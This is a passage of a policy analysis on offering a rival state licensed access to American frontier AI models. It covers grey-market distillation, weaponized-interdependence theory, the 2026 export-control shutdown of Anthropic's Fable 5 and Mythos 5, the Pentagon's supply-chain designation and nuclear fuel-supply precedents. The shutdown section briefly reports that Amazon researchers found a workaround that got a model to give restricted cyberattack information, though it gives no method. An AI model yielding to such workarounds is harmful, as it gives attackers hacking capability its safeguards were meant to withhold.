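Answers from American models still reach China despite a ban on Chinese users. Uren describes a grey market of resellers whose customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. These customers pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because the resellers also sell records of customers' conversations to Chinese developers. Uren doubts that the US government can do much about such a profitable trade.

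If legal access drew customers away from the resellers, the resellers would have fewer conversations to sell. But legal access would have to compete with the resellers' prices, and most of their customers would stay with them if the agreement covered only ministries. Chinese AI companies would also keep using resellers if the agreement excluded them. The licensed service would then become a second source of answers alongside the resellers.

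The second source could be large. Anthropic's September figures for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI average about 2 million exchanges a day if spread across May, June and July. A million officials each using 10,000 tokens a day would produce 10 million exchanges of the length assumed above. If their government saved one in five, it would match the alleged traffic, though most of those exchanges would probably be less useful for training.

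The ban also tightened in late 2026. New American rules on overseas data centres and stronger blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A licence would add more to what leaks if the ban is working well than if it is working poorly.

A licence gives the provider a named customer with something to lose. Researchers are working on ways to detect whether a developer trained a student model on a particular model's answers, and such methods would make a contract easier to enforce. For now, giving a million officials general access would probably leak more than the ban does. A narrow service that hid the model's reasoning and excluded programming might add very little to what already leaks.

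Copying also weakens the threat to end access, because the rival could keep using the student model after the provider closed its account. In the earlier theft example, access deterred an attempt when it was worth 40 to the rival but not when it was worth 20. A student that could replace half of what the service provides would reduce the rival's loss from 40 to 20, so the threat would no longer deter theft.

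## Dependence on a foreign supplier as a source of power

Relying on the service makes a rival more afraid of losing access, although copying reduces that fear. A country that has organised its hospitals, tax offices and software defences around a foreign model would find losing it painful. Governments worried about this kind of dependence long before AI. In the early twentieth century Germany tried to develop wireless communication because Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables.

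*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the best-known theory of how a state gains power from a network that others need. The theory concerns banking and the internet, and only part of it carries over to AI.

### How hubs give states power

Farrell and Newman argued that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, which carry most of the traffic. Many scholars had instead expected globalisation to spread power around by connecting everyone to everyone else. Hubs grow because newcomers usually join whatever is already well connected. If one exchange has 30 connections and another has 10, a newcomer that chooses in proportion to existing connections is three times as likely to join the first, so the gap between them tends to grow. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, so leaving an established hub makes little sense unless many others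 leave too.

Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or to cut others off (the chokepoint effect).

Farrell and Newman set two conditions: the state needs legal or physical control over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that let it use that control. The United States met only part of the second condition with the internet. Its intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of foreign data from American companies, which a former director of the National Security Agency called "a home game for us". But it had no institution that could order those companies to cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests anyway. With bank payments, the United States and its allies could both collect data and cut countries off, as long as they agreed.

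Some markets have no hub to control. Oil comes from so many sellers that a buyer can usually replace one with another.

### Objections to the theory

A state that uses a hub against others gives them a reason to leave the hub. Farrell and Newman accepted this and gave China as one example. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of its supply chains in 2018, the Chinese government seems to have started rethinking its reliance on foreign chips. Drezner (2020) gave an example in which China applied the pressure, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a volume of responses he edited with Farrell and Newman. China withheld rare-earth minerals from Japan in 2010, and in the long run this weakened its ability to coerce anyone with them.

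The usual reply is that dependent states take a long time to leave. Drezner described Russian, Chinese and European attempts to move away from the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". He added that a state that controls a hub can act without allies and can use the hub against friends as easily as enemies. Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger to American power was that allies would leave, because they have more capacity than Russia or China to build alternatives.

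Companies may also resist orders to cut off service. According to RUSI, Microsoft promised in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. But when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company complied before arguing against the restrictions. A later court victory would do little to help a ministry that had already lost access to its model.

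Another objection is that dependence is often mutual. The United States relies on China for rare earths, and in 2025 it softened some of its own threats to avoid losing that supply. However, supplying something others need does not always bring influence. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. The interviews suggested that ASML by itself gave the Netherlands little leverage over Washington. China is a much larger power, and its hold on minerals might make the United States hesitate before cutting off its access to a model. That would weaken the threat to end access, but it would also make the service more dependable.

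Finally, a cut-off can hurt a country without changing what it does. Drezner noted that American financial sanctions had not won concessions from Iran or Venezuela. Sanctions are more likely to work when the demand is clear and neither side expects much future conflict. A demand that China not steal model weights is clear, but the United States and China do expect future conflict.

### How well frontier AI fits

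Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, because a few American companies run most of the best models. Computing power is even more concentrated. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimated that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The American share was equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the Chinese share to about 231,000. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of about 79,000.

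Costs also favour concentration. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it would cost over $20 billion. A developer has to spend that money however many customers it has. Drezner thought networks that need such large investments were harder for a newcomer to disrupt.

The United States also has the laws for AI that it lacked for the internet. It can compel providers to hand over foreigners' data, and it showed in June 2026 that export controls can stop foreigners from using a model. So it can probably exercise both effects over AI.

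The comparison is weaker on how hard it is to leave. A bank needs the payment network that other banks use, but a model translates a letter equally well whether or not anyone else uses it. More customers help fund the developer's next model, but that gives any one customer little reason to stay. Dependence on an AI provider is therefore closer to a buyer's ordinary dependence on a seller, which Drezner thought was easier to escape than dependence on a network.

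Countries can also turn to other suppliers. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judged in 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already good enough for most business work. DeepSeek's V4 cost about one-seventh as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, although American government testers put it about eight months behind the frontier. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A country that switched to an open-weight model would need chips to run it.

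The theory fits China less well than almost any other country. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, describes an "N-2 problem" in which only two of the world's N states, one of them China, can try to control every layer of AI technology themselves, and the rest depend on those two.

An official offer would also make China warier than an ordinary commercial service would. Drezner observed that many hubs grew because private companies ran them and nobody had yet thought of using them as weapons. Energy networks produced fewer successful cases of coercion because the state's role was obvious from the start, which put potential members on their guard. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on access to a model would be political from the first day, and the Chinese officials involved would already understand how chokepoints work.

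### What Farrell and others have written about AI

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a plan to control the export of advanced chips. According to a post by Farrell reprinted in New Savanna's *Henry Farrell* (2025), the plan aimed to keep the most advanced AI from China while leaving most other countries enough access that American companies would not lose their export markets.

In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell later described the bet behind such policies. Officials believed that AI able to match people at most intellectual work was close, that whoever built it first would probably win a lasting advantage, and that control over chips would let the United States get there first. Farrell doubted that such AI was near and thought future technologies would be harder to control than officials expected. His doubt about timing looks weaker after models such as Mythos,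 but China's progress despite the chip controls supports his view that control would be difficult. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that year, Farrell and Newman argued that the United States had to adapt to a world in which other powers had chokepoints too.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicted in September 2026 that most countries would get broad access to ordinary models, while access to the best models would vary by partner. It argued that American leverage over allies will last only if the gap in ability remains large and allies find the terms credible enough to stay. Both conditions are harder to meet with China, which is only months behind and has little reason to trust the terms.

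### What breaks when the service stops

How much power a supplier gains depends on what its customer uses the model for. The times below are rough guesses, except the one for cyber defence. That comes from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months (cited in the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026).

| Use of the model | What happens if it stops | How the customer could replace it | Time needed |
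|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience, such as drafting letters | Staff work more slowly | Almost any other model | Days |
| A ministry's workflow, such as processing benefit claims | Claims pile up | Another model, after changing and retesting the software around it | Weeks to months |
| Cyber defence | New flaws go unfound | A weaker model until an equal one appears | Six to nine months |
| A weapon | Commanders lose a system they planned around | A model the military holds itself, after new trials | Months to years |

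A ministry's workflow takes longer to replace than a tool used for convenience because the model is only one part of it. Suppose a model reads benefit claims, looks up tax records and drafts decisions. The ministry has tested which instructions produce correct decisions and how often the model makes mistakes. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the ministry has to repeat much of that testing before it can trust the results. Keeping staff who can process claims by hand would make the ministry less dependent on the model, but it would lose some of the savings from automation.

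Losing access is worse in cyber defence because the attacker may still have the tool that the defender has lost. CEPA, another think tank, concluded that the June cut-off hurt cyber defenders, although Washington meant it to stop attackers. If the United States planned a cyberattack on China, it would have an obvious reason to first withdraw the model China used for defence.

A simple way to compare these cases is

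loss from a cut-off ≈ loss per day × days until replacement.

A foreign supplier's power over a customer comes largely from how long the customer would take to replace the service. Suppose a translation service saves a government $100,000 a day and takes five days to replace. Losing it would cost the government about $500,000. Losing a cyber defence worth only $50,000 a day that takes 200 days to replace would cost $10 million, or 20 times as much. A customer can shorten the replacement time by keeping a second model tested and ready.

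This creates a problem for anyone who wants to use access to deter theft, since the threat to end access works only if losing it would hurt. Losing help with drafting letters would hardly hurt China, which could replace the service within days. Losing a cyber defence or a weapon would hurt far more, but Beijing would be least willing to entrust those uses to an American company, and Washington would be least willing to supply them.

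### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

The US Department of Defense has itself objected to depending on Anthropic. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company authorised to run its models on classified American government networks. The Pentagon initially accepted limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the limits.

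In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) notes that the government had previously reserved this label for US adversaries and never applied it to an American company. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

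On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The court reasoned that the department had sufficient grounds to see a risk in building Claude further into its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the principle is that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

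The legal position is not entirely settled. The Pentagon had made its designation under two separate laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation under the other law unlawful. According to Press Rundown, Anthropic said it disagreed with the Washington ruling and was considering further review.

Still, the Pentagon had advantages that no Chinese ministry would have. It could negotiate with a company subject to American law, and it ran the model on its own government's networks. If it feared the company's influence anyway, Beijing would have much stronger reasons to fear it, because it would also have to worry about the American government. Running the model in a Chinese data centre would not remove the problem, since the Pentagon worried even about a model on classified networks.

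The ruling concerns military use, including defence contractors' work for the Pentagon, and doesn't imply that a hospital should avoid Claude. A rival could likewise accept an American model for civilian work while keeping it out of its armed forces. But Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, argued that the designation and the restrictions on Mythos were leading some nations to consider building their own AI on Chinese open models, according to UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*.

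### Plans for sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country controls itself. The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order on Anthropic's models. The package includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, and is meant to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026, *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, according to Consensus Drift's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*.

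The order then strengthened her case. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, of the Dutch far right, called for European AI.

A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI questioned whether such efforts would bring real independence. A British model might free the armed forces from an American company's rules, but Britain would still need foreign chips to train and run it. If the model fell a year behind, its users would have to choose between a weaker tool and an American one.

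Abecassis and colleagues call this a choice between dependency and weakness. They think a single middle-sized country cannot afford to stay at the frontier, so they want several to pool their computers, researchers and data. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The EU plans five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, the five together would have slightly less than half the computing power the United States had in October 2025. Newer chips will be faster, but the United States will also be buying them.

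Many countries, such as Singapore, are building on open-weight models instead. Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen. ORF Middle East called this a choice between "two kinds of dependencies", because the developer of an open-weight model usually keeps its training data and methods secret, and the model could contain hidden flaws. But Singapore can keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba stops publishing new versions, whereas a user of an American API may lose the service overnight.

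None of these plans would make a middle power independent soon, but they would give it a fallback that may be enough for most government work. China already has far more to fall back on, including its own developers and chip makers. It could use an American model in its hospitals and keep a Chinese one ready to take over. Beijing would accept that arrangement more readily than real dependence, but Washington would gain very little power from it.

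## Withdrawal of access

A country's need for a second model in reserve depends on how likely it is to lose access to the first. Access is revocable if the provider or the leader's government can end it, which requires the technical means to switch the service off and the legal authority to order it. Revocability does not measure how likely either is to use that power.

A provider is always technically able to cut off access through an API, and can cut off a hosted deployment as long as the hardware protecting the weights remains secure. The provider can reserve the right to end the service in its contract, while the leading state's government has to rely on export controls, sanctions or some other law. The supplier's willingness to withdraw access is the hardest to judge in advance, because it depends on politics and on how much money and goodwill the supplier would lose.

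The leader offers access instead of weights largely because it can take access back, but the same power makes the service unreliable for the recipient. Unreliability also weakens the leader's threat, since a recipient has a reason to behave only if good behaviour keeps the service running. Roughly,

penalty for misconduct = A × (chance of losing access after misconduct − chance of losing it anyway),

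where A is the value of continued access, as in the earlier theft example. Suppose access is worth 40 and misconduct brings a 50 per cent chance of losing it. If a well-behaved recipient never loses access, the penalty is 20. If a well-behaved recipient has a 30 per cent chance of losing it anyway, the penalty is only 8.

In June 2026 foreign governments saw how they could lose a model through no fault of their own.

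### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public. Anthropic said the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

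On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his researchers had got Fable to give restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a security threat.

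A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter required a licence to export either model or to transfer it to a foreign national inside the United States, with penalties for violations. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

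Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working, but some customers had to search their systems for anything that used the banned models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some business software adopts the latest model automatically, so a company might be using Fable without having chosen it.

Officials gave various reasons for the order. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group was already using Amazon's method.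 It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI ‘kill switch’* mentions another explanation, that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and were not targeting Britain or Europe. If so, foreign users lost the service because an export control was a convenient way to pressure an American company.

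Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Kimi is Chinese, so if Anthropic is right, the ban did not deny China any capability described in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models it had tested, whereas the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

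The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the permission included their foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos before the French government could. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable began returning worldwide on 1 July.

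In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted more harmless programming work. The company promised American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. A rival government that used the service after such a settlement would have more reason to worry about what Anthropic told Washington.

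### Whether the law allowed it

The order relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public notice. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Export controls are harder to apply to a model than to a chip, because an API user never receives the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that these controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to this use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate.

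The government could argue that a user can distil a model from its answers, so giving access amounts to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

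These doubts would help a Chinese ministry less than a British company. The Harvard essay called it odd that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. That rule would fit an order against China much better. The United States could also use sanctions, which already bar American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia.

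The models stopped running despite the legal doubt. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

### How allies fared

Britain asked for an exemption within days. City AM, citing the Telegraph, reports that one source put the chance of special treatment at zero. It also says officials thought any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) reports that another official told the New York Post that exempting an ally would be "completely illogical".

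Those officials were anonymous. Diplomats at the G7 summit in Evian that week described a more open discussion. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that several countries talked to Lutnick about access for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. President Macron of France planned to push for European access through such an arrangement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). No ally is known to have received an exemption before the controls ended for everyone.

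Even then, allies did not regain full access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking them from the most powerful models. The European Commission was seeking Mythos through Project Glasswing and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. A week before that report, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI equipment, but joining did not give them access to the most powerful models.

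The White House also gained influence over new releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the president's 2 June executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The think tank, which opposes the administration on most issues, argued that OpenAI's agreement was hardly voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. In early August the administration reportedly finished its rules for reviewing new models but did not publish them.

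By mid-July the government was also deciding who could join the two companies' restricted programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, according to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had previously chosen their own partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. A foreign ministry that negotiated terms with Anthropic might therefore still need Washington's approval for each new model.

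In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*).

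On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this decision. American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain lost early access for a few weeks at most, but it had no say in the original decision.

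### Earlier withdrawals of digital services

Before June 2026, several technology companies had withdrawn services for political or legal reasons. In June 2024, OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their use of its API from 9 July. It said it was acting against traffic from places it did not support. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered free use of their own models to developers who switched.

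Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, effective immediately, though no government had ordered it to. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

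In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and other services because of the sanctions, although India had not adopted them. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after withdrawing them.

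The third dispute began in August 2025, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The company said it had based its review on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had already begun moving its data elsewhere. Microsoft withdrew some services from part of an American ally's armed forces for breaking its terms of service, without an order from the US government.

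Several parties could cause a recipient to lose access. A Chinese ministry could lose access to an American model because of a president's order, a provider's new policy or a newspaper investigation, and an agreement between the two governments would directly bind only the president.

### What a rival could infer

Allies did nothing to cause the June order, and good relations did not exempt them. For a rival, this is worse than a severe punishment for cheating, because it might lose access even if it follows the rules. The Chinese government would reasonably expect to be treated no better than Britain, and probably worse, since American politicians are far more suspicious of China.

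The comparison has limits. Britain and France had no agreement with Washington that guaranteed them access to Fable. A formal deal with China could include notice periods and agreed grounds for suspension, so a sudden cut-off would be a breach. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, whereas Britain had to rely on persuasion. But persuasion seems to have worked for Britain in October, and a Chinese minister would have less success lobbying the White House for early access to a hacking model.

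Defenders of American suppliers can reply that Fable came back within weeks. It was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5 per cent of a year. An outage of that length every year would leave a rival with 95 per cent of the service, well above the 77 per cent it needed to expect in the earlier theft example. The risk of a permanent cut-off matters much more. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that access ends for good, the average share of the service that the rival can expect over ten years is

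(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ÷ 10 ≈ 76 per cent,

which is slightly too little to deter theft with those numbers. The June outage also hit a model that had been on sale for three days, so few customers had time to build anything important on it. A sudden loss after three years would hurt far more, even if it lasted no longer.

Another reply is that a supplier loses money and influence when it cuts off customers. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order undermined the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreigners to look for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration eventually published more about its intelligence gathering and added safeguards for foreigners, partly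 because of the commercial damage. Distrust lasted anyway, and European judges later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

Similar worries arose in June 2026. Sacks warned that restricting access to the best models would depart from the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. These concerns may have contributed to the quick reversal, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this explanation to commentators, not officials.

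These drawbacks may not restrain Washington much. Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), which quotes Leicht, also reports that the research firm Gartner expected more such interventions. If the American lead shrinks, the government may become more careful.

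Commercial pressure would also protect a Chinese ministry less than it protected Fable's other users. Anthropic was serving hundreds of millions of people when it shut Fable off, and had a strong reason to restore it. A restricted service for a few Chinese ministries would bring in much less money, and Anthropic gave up far more than that in 2025 when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. A politician in Washington might also gain support by demanding that the service stay off.

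## Reactor fuel supplied in place of enrichment technology

Nuclear power posed a similar problem decades before AI. A reactor needs enriched uranium, but a plant that enriches uranium can also make material for a bomb. The countries with such plants therefore offered to sell the fuel and keep the technology.

Reactors mostly use uranium in which 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Natural uranium has about 139 other atoms, nearly all uranium-238, for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment removes these other atoms. A plant that enriches uranium to 4 per cent for reactor fuel removes 115 of the 139, or 83 per cent, leaving 24. The same machines can remove most of the remaining 24 to reach the 90 per cent uranium-235 suitable for a weapon. Spent fuel is also sensitive because a state can extract plutonium from it for a bomb.

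### India's Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium to India's power station at Tarapur for 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel there and to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over the safeguards in 1971, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

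Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the lower house of India's parliament that by March 1978 a shipment of 7.6 tonnes of enriched uranium was six months late and the station was producing less electricity (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, 1978). President Carter had promised the fuel in a speech to India's parliament that January, but an independent American regulator also had to approve it. Desai said he could have had "a copious supply immediately" by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that he would rather close the plant.

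An American law passed in 1978 then required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors from September 1980. India replied that the law could not change an agreement made in 1963. Carter overrode the regulator to approve two more shipments, but only one had arrived by April 1981, when American negotiators suggested ending the agreement by consent, according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). In the same debate, a member read out a warning that an American official, Warren Christopher, had given Congress in 1980. Christopher said that if the United States stopped the shipments, India might consider itself free of its obligations and extract plutonium from the American fuel it already had.

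In July 1982 Washington proposed that France supply the fuel on the 1963 terms. India agreed, but France then wanted safeguards to continue after 1993 and India refused, as its foreign minister explained in *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. French fuel arrived in May 1983. Ten years later, with the arrangement about to expire, France announced that it would stop supplying fuel but indicated that it might continue if India signed the treaty, according to India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*.

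The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes how the United States reopened nuclear trade with India through a 2006 law and a later agreement. India still wanted access to enrichment technology, and in June 2010 it asked to be exempt from any limits that supplier countries placed on selling enrichment equipment, according to a chronology by NTI (2011), an American non-profit.

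### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif was a joint company that enriched uranium in France for France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. The partners paid for the plant and bought its fuel, but only France had access to the technology. In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion towards building the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries.

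Iran cancelled the contract after the 1979 revolution because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. The two countries then argued over the money until the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion for its loan and interest. By then Iran wanted the fuel, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Arms Control Association's account of this history, adds that Iran uses the refusal to argue that it has to make its own fuel.

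Iran still owned 10 per cent of Eurodif indirectly, through its 40 per cent share of a company that held 25 per cent. But the French foreign ministry said that Iran had no access to the technology and no right to any enriched uranium (*Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position*, 2007, reproduced by Iran Watch). By 2007, France was also withholding Iran's dividends because of United Nations sanctions.

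### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish a power reactor at Bushehr, on Iran's southern coast, that a German company had abandoned. In February 2005 it signed a contract to fuel the reactor for ten years and take back the spent fuel. John Bolton, then a US State Department official, had warned Congress that Iran could make more than 80 weapons from five or six years' worth of spent fuel if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a plant to extract the plutonium. The return clause reduced this danger but did not remove it, because spent fuel has to cool in Iran for two to five years before it can be moved, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*.

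The first fuel was ready in April 2005. Kerr reported in *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* that Russia had promised to deliver it by March 2007. The first shipment did not arrive until that December. Russia blamed unpaid bills for the delays and Iran blamed Western pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*. Both explanations may be right. An American official had said in 2005 that Russia would not complete the reactor until Iran met its international obligations.

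Russia delivered about 82 tonnes of fuel to Iran's Bushehr reactor in eight shipments. Russia's foreign ministry said Iran now had no objective need to enrich uranium, because the contract covered fuel for the reactor's whole working life. An Iranian official replied that the delivery had nothing to do with halting enrichment, according to Iran Watch's *Russia Supplies Fuel for Iran's Bushehr Reactor* (2007).

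Russia has since been a fairly loyal supplier, though Iran continued to enrich uranium throughout. The head of Russia's state nuclear company told Balakirev (2026), in *Лихачев*, that Russia kept 20 specialists at Bushehr through the worst of the 2026 war. Russia is also building two more reactors there.

### A reserve that no single supplier controls

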